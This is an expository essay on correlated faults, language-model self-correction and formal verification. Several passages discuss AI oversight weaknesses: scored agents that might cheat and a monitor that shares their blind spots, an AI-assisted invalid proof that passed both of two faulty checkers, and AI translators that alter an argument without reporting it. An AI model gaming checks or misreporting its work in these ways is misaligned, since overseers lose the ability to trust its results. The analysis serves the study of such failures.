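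*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) puts the Pentium's error rate at about one in 9 billion random divisions at double precision. Real data are not random, and calculations that started from 1 could hit a wrong division every few minutes. A mathematician named Nicely noticed the fault while working on prime numbers. Intel at first called it "an extremely minor technical problem" but, after weeks of bad publicity, agreed to replace the chips at a cost of $475 million (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

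The Pentium did correct itself, but its corrections relied on guesses from the table, so they could not make up for the table's missing entries. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware to catch such errors while the hardware runs. For division, a checker could multiply the answer by the divisor and compare the result with the original number. This works as long as the multiplication doesn't depend on the faulty table.

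### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy for faults shared by every copy of a program is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the versions vote on the output. Many early advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, which would make this as effective as voting among independent components.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be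 accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

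Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. Four others compared the cosines of angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification, and the shared failures involved students at both universities.

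This is common-cause failure, in which several components or checkers fail together because they share a fault. Knight and Leveson mention an example from machinery, an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. In programs, the shared fault may be only a tendency among programmers to make the same mistakes, rather than a flaw in any document or component.

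### The dispute over the experiment

Defenders of N-version programming objected strongly, most prominently Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop the method and whose definitions of fault, error and failure appear above. He and his former students called Knight and Leveson's experiment a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers". They argued that it had not followed the method's rules for keeping teams apart and for testing. They also thought the program was too small to allow much variety, and said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

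In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avižienis's published method. Their programs failed on average 0.07 percent of the time, a lower rate than their critics had reported for any version. The acceptance tests were in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson argued that the programs in both experiments were small by professional standards, and that the critics' 64-page specification described the algorithms in such detail that the versions written from it could hardly differ. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't measure whether failures coincide.

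Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of Avižienis's former students, argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only when a majority of versions make similar mistakes, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases in which most versions failed in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when it needs to. Otherwise, a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Their reply is right for an aircraft in flight, but less so for equipment that can fall back on a safe state. Their original paper describes a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red whenever its two programs disagree. A disagreement delays the trains but endangers nobody, and comparing two versions is worthwhile even if they sometimes fail together.

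The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow claim that versions of a program do not fail independently. A NASA-led project produced 20 versions of another program, using a method close to the one their critics recommended. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* analysed the project and also found that the failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that did the analysis. Neither side had data on whether professional programmers share fewer mistakes than students, or more.

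In the experiment, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate to 0.004 percent, less than a fifteenth of the rate for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 percent, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of more than thirty. Knight and Leveson drew a limited conclusion, since they thought that other programs might behave differently and that more versions might make up for the shared failures.

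### Why separate programmers fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how failures can coincide without any contact between the programmers. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose programs would get that input wrong. An easy input has a θ near zero and a hard one has a larger θ. If E stands for the average over all the inputs the system will meet, and Var for the variance, then

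P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Independence would require zero variance, meaning every input would have to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

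The effect can be much larger in software. Suppose every program handles 90 percent of loan applications correctly, but each of the remaining applications is complicated enough that one program in ten gets it wrong. A single version fails 1 percent of the time, as in the voting example. A vote among three fails 0.28 percent of the time, about nine times as often as independence predicts. If instead 2 percent of applications were hard and half of all programs got each of them wrong, a single version and the vote would both fail 1 percent of the time. Where most programmers make the same mistake, the faulty versions outvote the correct ones, so adding versions makes the vote wrong more often.

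In one example, Eckhardt and Lee start with versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 uses and ask how many it takes to get below one failure in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but under their model it takes seventeen. They invented the spread of difficulty for this example because nobody had yet measured one, so the seventeen illustrates the problem and is not an estimate for any real system. They also note that two particular versions might fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together, but it is hard to know that one has such a pair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

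A small amount of sharing is enough to spoil the arithmetic of voting. Return to the three components that each fail 1 percent of the time, and suppose that a tenth of those failures come from a cause that strikes all of them at once. The shared cause then brings the group down with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, at 0.009 per component, still have to coincide by chance:

0.001 + 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³ ≈ 0.0012

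The group now fails four times as often. Four fifths of its failures come from the shared cause, so adding more components hardly helps.

| Share of each component's failures that strike all at once | Three components | Five components |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 percent | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10 percent | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

Going from three components to five makes the group thirty times as reliable if the components fail independently. If a tenth of component failures have a shared cause, the two extra components prevent only about a fifth of the group's failures, and the money would be better spent on finding that cause.

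This matters again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification, which used to be too expensive outside safety-critical work. But versions from one model may share that model's usual errors, and a language model reviewing its own answers may have the same problem.

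### Faults that correction removes, preserves or hides

Self-correction works best against random, isolated errors, such as a flipped bit in memory or a sensor that briefly gives a wild reading. These are errors in the strict sense, and they leave no fault behind once the system restores the right value. Silver may well have been justified in saying that the Machines' circuits corrected nearly all errors of this kind.

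A lasting fault can survive the correction of every error it causes, and in a voting system this can be dangerous. Suppose one of three components breaks permanently and the other two go on outvoting it. Users notice nothing, but both of the remaining components must now work every time. If each fails 1 percent of the time, the system fails with probability

2*p* − *p*² = 0.0199

which is nearly twice the failure rate of one component on its own. For this reason a voting system ought to report every disagreement, even when it gives the right answer. A programmer's workaround can hide a deeper fault in much the same way.

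A system preserves a fault when the standard it corrects towards contains that fault. Examples are the biased sensor, the mistyped income in three databases, the missing table entries, the specification with the wrong requirements, and a mistake that most of the voters share. In each case, the system may report no errors, and the report may be accurate by the only standard the system has.

The four Machines could share a fault of this kind even if they did not rely on one another's data. The same company built all of them, so all four may have inherited a fault from one of the ten design steps. A count of the unsold steel is better evidence than the Machines' agreement, because it comes from the warehouses and not from the Machines.

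## How well language models find their own mistakes

In intrinsic self-correction, a language model reviews its own answer without outside information about whether the answer is right. Suppose a bank asks a model to write a program that calculates loan repayments. If the model only rereads the program and changes a line, the correction is intrinsic. If it first runs the program and sees that a £10,000 loan never gets paid off, it has outside evidence of a mistake. Retrieved documents can also supply such evidence, as can a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a mathematical proof. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an improvement made with outside help does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

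Early experiments often tested finding errors and fixing them together. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models asked to do both with their own reasoning often failed to improve, and tended to get worse. Some earlier successes had depended on experimenters telling the model which answers were wrong, which kept it from changing correct answers to incorrect ones. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and concluded that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was. When self-correction did succeed, the model usually had a reliable way to detect errors.

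### What a review must do to help

Review improves a model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and a model that is usually right has far more answers to spoil than to correct. For example, a model that is right 95 percent of the time would get 3,800 of 4,000 questions right and 200 wrong. If on review it flagged 5 percent of the right answers (190) and changed half of those to wrong ones, it would lose 95. If it also flagged 30 percent of the wrong answers (60) and corrected half of those, it would gain 30. It would then have 3,735 right answers, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 93.4 percent, even though it was six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

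Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the general formula. If *a* is the accuracy before the review, *t* the share of wrong answers the model flags, *f* the share of right answers it flags, *r* the share of flagged wrong answers it repairs and *d* the share of flagged right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *t* × *r* − *a* × *f* × *d*

and the review produces a gain only if

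*t* / *f* > *a* × *d* / [(1 − *a*) × *r*]

When *r* and *d* are equal, the right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 19 for the model in the example, and its review reached only 6. The same review would break even for a model that was right about 86 percent of the time, and would raise a model that was right 60 percent of the time to 64.5 percent. If a developer improves a model without improving its review, a review step that used to help may therefore start to lower accuracy.

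Outside evidence helps largely by reducing *f*. If the bank's model revises only programs that fail a sound test, it does not change the working ones, and every repair adds a working program.

Without outside evidence, a model could instead revise only the answers it reports low confidence in. That works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. With no other context, Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent of the matches right and reported an average confidence of 67 percent. DeepSeek V4 got 23 percent right and reported 88 percent. Within five of the six models, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Three exam answers on one topic make a very small test, but Chen, Qu and Wang reached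 a similar view with a wider range of questions. They looked for combinations of model and task in which revising only low-confidence answers might help, and found only one marginal case.

### Tasks that suit unaided review

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav and colleagues, who gave five models several sets of problems. One set consisted of satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver must make each of several variables true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going down the list. Another set consisted of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, many of which also allow some check on an answer, though usually not such a simple one.

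| Model | Puzzles: percent right before and after review | Multiple choice: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's first answers to the puzzles included about 32 right ones for every wrong one, which would normally make review risky. Its score still rose because the review changed no right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku's review changed 12.75 percent of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. In a word game where one player gives clues to another, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

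Review improved the pooled results of the five models on every set of problems, so the unqualified claim that language models can't correct themselves no longer holds. Across the kinds of question in the reasoning test that supplied the multiple-choice set, Stav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the average gain and how checkable the questions were, although language models rated the checkability. But review takes extra computation, so a fairer comparison would be with a model that answers each question several times and returns its most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that this method could beat self-correction with the same amount of computation. Stav and colleagues left the comparison for later work.

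Unaided review also works for some matters of tone. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a small model to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. When they inserted an instruction to be immoral, the model's internal state shifted towards toxicity at once, regardless of the earlier rounds, so the model was correcting towards the latest instruction.

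Review can still make a strong model's answers much worse. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several self-correction methods on five tasks, including a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Under Self-Refine, a well-known method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, DeepSeek-R1's average over the five tasks fell from 69 to 61 percent. On the number puzzle, the review corrected 5 percent of its answers and spoiled 38 percent. The five-task average rose to 72 percent when the model instead restated the problem in general terms and then solved it again.

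One reported figure looks odd. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini on the number puzzle fell from 87 percent to zero under a method that had it draw up a checklist. The model seems more likely to have stopped writing its answers in the form the scoring program expected than to have lost all ability to solve the puzzles on rereading them.

### Repairs to the format

Chen, Qu and Wang studied how cut-off answers can distort measurements of self-correction. A scoring program looks for a final answer in the model's text and marks the question wrong if it can't find one. If a model reasons correctly but runs out of space before stating its answer, then states it on review, its score goes up. The experimenter records a successful self-correction, although the model has found no mistake. Conversely, a model that answers correctly at first but runs out of space on review can lose credit for its answer.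 When Chen, Qu and Wang ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of instructions, one of which often led to cut-off answers, review appeared harmful with one set and beneficial with the other.

They therefore split each change in accuracy into cases where the program could read both answers and cases where it could read only one. Where unreadable answers were common, format accounted for more of the change than content did. They tested this further by forcing a readable answer from the reasoning the models had already written, which removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent effect of review and its effect on readable answers.

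The smallest models, with 2 billion parameters or fewer, did change their minds, often for the worse. Those with 4 to 12 billion hardly did. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained up to 27.5 percentage points from review, yet in all five comparisons the net gain among readable answers was exactly zero. (Chen, Qu and Wang relied on free access to these two and lost some of the data, so they treat this part as exploratory.)

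Format repair is useful to an institution whose software has to read the answers, but it is not evidence that the model can tell when it is wrong. Some of the gains Stav and colleagues measured may come from format repair, since they counted repaired and spoiled answers without separating format from content.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it didn't notice it, or because it noticed but couldn't fix it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tried to make noticing easy by showing eight small models the right answer beside their own reasoning on questions they had answered wrongly. Each model was asked to write a hint that did not give the answer away, and then tried the question again with its hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percent, and gains tended to be smaller when the hints were longer. Igitkhanian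 and Arakelyan argue that a model which fails with the answer in front of it is unlikely to succeed without it. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because writing a useful hint is a different skill from solving a problem again. The largest of the models had 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading ones.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors on school mathematics problems. That model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 17 percent, while GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku 29 percent of 148. Li suggests that weaker models make many arithmetic slips, which a second look can catch, while stronger models go wrong by misunderstanding the problem. This may well be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With only 30 errors,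 DeepSeek-Chat's true rate could be from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes the other two results. All three models are also now old.

In the same experiment, Li asked Claude 3 Haiku whether its wrong solutions contained an error, and it reported one in only 10 percent of them. Yet it corrected 29 percent when told to check its work. It had apparently solved some problems afresh without locating the mistake, which is a better reason to treat finding and fixing errors separately. Li gave the models only their wrong answers to correct, so these figures don't show how many right answers the same instruction would have made wrong.

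Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error and does not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's text) / (success rate when it is in the user's text)

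A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the same errors are in its own text instead of the user's. If the rate falls from 80 to 28 percent, the blind spot is 65 percent. The average for 14 openly available models was 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89 percent, so most of the failures were not due to ignorance. Tsui attributes them to training, because the examples of good answers from which these models learned rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

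Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or none. Most leading models now work this way, so Tsui's main figure applies to an older kind of system. Tsui also warns that the figure comes from planted errors and is not an estimate of how often models miss their own. For errors that models had made unprompted, the experiment gives only a minimum. The models caught between 4 and 11 percent of these errors once someone else appeared to have written the text. Every planted text contained an error, so the success of "Wait" does not show how many correct answers it would disturb.

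Reasoning models may already do much of their correcting before they answer, which would explain why a separate review added little to Gemini 3 Pro's results outside the puzzles. None of these experiments on unaided review included the leading models released in the autumn of 2026. A developer who relies on one of those models to correct itself would need to measure how often it fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones on the kinds of questions the operator uses it for.

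### One model checking another

Tsui's result suggests having a second model check the answer, since any error would then come from outside the model checking it. But the second model may make the same mistake, which would be a common-cause failure like those among Knight and Leveson's programs.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed.

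Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two models that are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of questions. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), therefore used a measure of the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions, it is about 81 percent. If they in fact agree on 90 percent, the measure is about 0.46, on a scale where zero means independence and 1 means complete agreement. (Their full version also takes account of the probability each model gives to every option.) They found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that models acting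 as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

Correlated errors can make checking much less effective. Suppose one model is wrong on 5 percent of four-option questions, a second model answers the same questions, and staff check every disagreement. If the second model is also wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the first, the two will agree on a wrong answer about 8 times in 10,000. If it instead misses half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer 150 times in 10,000. The second model still catches 70 percent of the first model's errors, which may justify its cost, but an institution that assumed independence would expect it to catch more than 98 percent.

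### Judging work that nobody can score

Those measurements use questions with known answers, but many of the decisions an institution cares about have no known answer, so checking them requires judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons that the researchers felt strongly about and in which one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference in these pairs 77 percent of the time.

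Claude Fable 5, the best of the models in August 2026, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, and Fable 5 already reached 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. With 92 pairs, someone guessing will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little. The low scores are still surprising because these models do well on other tests.

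The test's weakness is that it judges models by what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before their discussions. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had done enough to form a considered opinion, since people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had used little computation. A model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right, but nobody would have a way to know it, so an operator could not rely on the model as a checker.

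Without this ability, automated researchers could waste effort on bad ideas faster than people can notice, as Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in presenting a larger test of 1,099 proposals.

### Correction with a score to aim at

AI agents did much better in another experiment published the same month. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program that measured the behaviour on three to five public benchmarks. The agents then read each other's scores and tried again.

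A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 60 to 80 percent, for example, achieved half of the possible improvement. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, so a method that achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

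For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven behaviours for which 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, but it does not affect the finding that the agents reduced the behaviours.

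Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems because public benchmarks already existed for them. An agent with poor judgement of its own ideas could still propose dozens of methods and keep the one that scored best, so the result is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE.

Agents that are scored may also cheat to raise their scores. The unseen benchmark was therefore stored where the operating system blocked the agents from reading it, and a monitor inspected their code for forbidden shortcuts. Like the agents, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots, and a language model graded the results on some benchmarks. Training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others.

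The bank could use this approach for errors it can check quickly and easily, such as a wrongly calculated repayment. It may take years to learn whether it should have made a particular loan, and it will usually never learn whether it was right to refuse an applicant.

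## What a proof of correctness covers

A test shows how a system behaves only on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. Formal verification, the process of proving a system correct, requires a specification, a mathematical model of the system, a proof that everything the model can do satisfies the specification, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof. The checker is usually a program because the proofs are long and tedious.

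Take the bank's rule that it refuses a loan if repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. Let *i* be the applicant's yearly income and *r* the yearly repayments, both in pence. The specification is that for every *i* and *r*,

the program refuses the loan if and only if *r* > 0.4*i*

To avoid fractions, the programmer makes the program refuse when 5*r* > 2*i*. The proof takes one line, since multiplying both sides of *r* > 2*i*/5 by 5 gives 5*r* > 2*i*, and it covers every applicant the bank will ever have.

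The bank can still refuse a loan wrongly, even though the algebra in the proof is correct, because the proof's model puts no limit on the size of whole numbers. Suppose the bank's computer stores them in 32 bits, so that any total above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. A company with an income of £12 million applies for a loan that would cost it £1 million a year. Twice its income is 2.4 billion pence, which the computer turns into about −1.9 billion, so the program refuses a loan it ought to approve.

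The specification, the assumptions and the proof checker can also contain faults. If the specification counts only the first applicant's income, a program that ignores a couple's second income will satisfy it. Somebody may have added a false assumption to complete a difficult step in the proof. The checker is also a program, so it may have a bug that makes it accept a step that doesn't follow.

### seL4 and CompCert

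seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that its C code does what an abstract specification requires. According to seL4, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The first report, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. On some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so the developers no longer have to assume that the compiler is right.

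seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains. The proof leaves out about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to behave as the model predicts. No device may overwrite the kernel's memory, so an operator who adds a device that writes to memory directly needs a verified driver for it, or the proof no longer applies. The proof that secrets cannot leak covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. The developers see the list as an advantage, because an examiner can concentrate on a few small items instead of thousands of lines of code. They advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions.

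CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C source code into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults in the compilers they tested, including the widely used GCC and LLVM.

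The faults the testers found in CompCert lay outside what Leroy had proved. Some were in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The testers found no faults in the verified middle of the compiler, although they found some in that part of every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time on the latest version of CompCert and could not make it produce wrong code. This is good evidence, obtained without relying on the proof, that proof removes faults.

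### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that, even in theory, no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave. A proof derives conclusions from premises about an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. Only observation can show whether the machine fits the premises, and observation never gives certainty.

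Several computer scientists protested that Fetzer had misunderstood the purpose of program verification. They argued that verifiers had not promised certainty about physical machines, and that engineers rely on calculations about idealised bridges without treating them as guarantees about real ones. The developers of seL4 accept Fetzer's premise, noting that a cosmic ray could change the computer's memory and that a proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

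Fetzer was right about certainty, but an operator can do without it. If the specification and the model are right and the proof is valid, the system cannot fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(wrong specification) + P(wrong model) + P(invalid proof)

Suppose an assessor puts these at 2 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The chance that the system ever fails is then at most 3.01 percent, and a perfect checker would lower that bound only to 3 percent. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the specification and the model, so more checking would help there.

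Fetzer's argument counts against Silver's claim that an error in the Machines' circuits would violate the laws of nature. The claim is about physical objects, so Silver's mathematicians could not establish it by calculation without evidence from the circuits themselves.

### Proofs too long to read

Proof is most useful to an operator who does not trust the developer. Anyone given the numbers 83 and 97 can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying them. The pair is a certificate, which is finite evidence that anyone can check by a simple procedure without trusting whoever produced it. A formal proof is also a certificate, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

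In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran some of the first checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

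The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that the code proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof added no assumptions of its own.

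None of these checks required trusting Alpöge or the AI, which weakens Silver's claim that no human could check the Machines. If each brain had produced a proof along with its design for the next, U.S. Robots could have run all ten proofs through one checker. The mathematicians would have needed to understand the specification and the checker, but not the designs.

Checking a proof this way may still take resources that the operator lacks. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory compiling the code. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). An operator with no other computer powerful enough would have to rely on the developer's machine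 to check the developer's proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean covers the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, so an attempt would expose the mistake. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept its proof.

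Long definitions make such mistakes harder to see. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the proof worked. A set of results that OpenAI released that autumn included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" might have assumed so.

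A checked proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The Lean proof can still be valid. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the system changed the argument without reporting it. So if a developer gives an operator a readable explanation of why a system is safe and a machine-checked proof, the check covers only the proof.

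### Faults in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every proof, accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, another proof checker.

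de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel failed to check one kind of expression, and the old nanoda checked that expression but missed a false name inside it. These faults did not have a common cause, and on proofs chosen at random the two checkers would hardly ever have failed together. The disproof contained exactly the expression that both would let through. Separate checkers therefore give less protection against a producer who can search for their weaknesses than against ordinary mistakes. (Kumar thought it a coincidence that the two faults came to light within days of each other, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.)

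People who build proof assistants disagree about how much a second checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught an invalid proof that the first had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialising in security had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This is some evidence for second checkers, although it came from a deliberate search for faults rather than from ordinary use.

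Even a sound kernel may be part of faulty software. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in how Lean handled text, not in its kernel, to make a nonsensical proof appear with the blue marks that mean Lean has checked it. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But the Lean community blog relied on checks of an exported copy, which contained only the proof and no code that could run.

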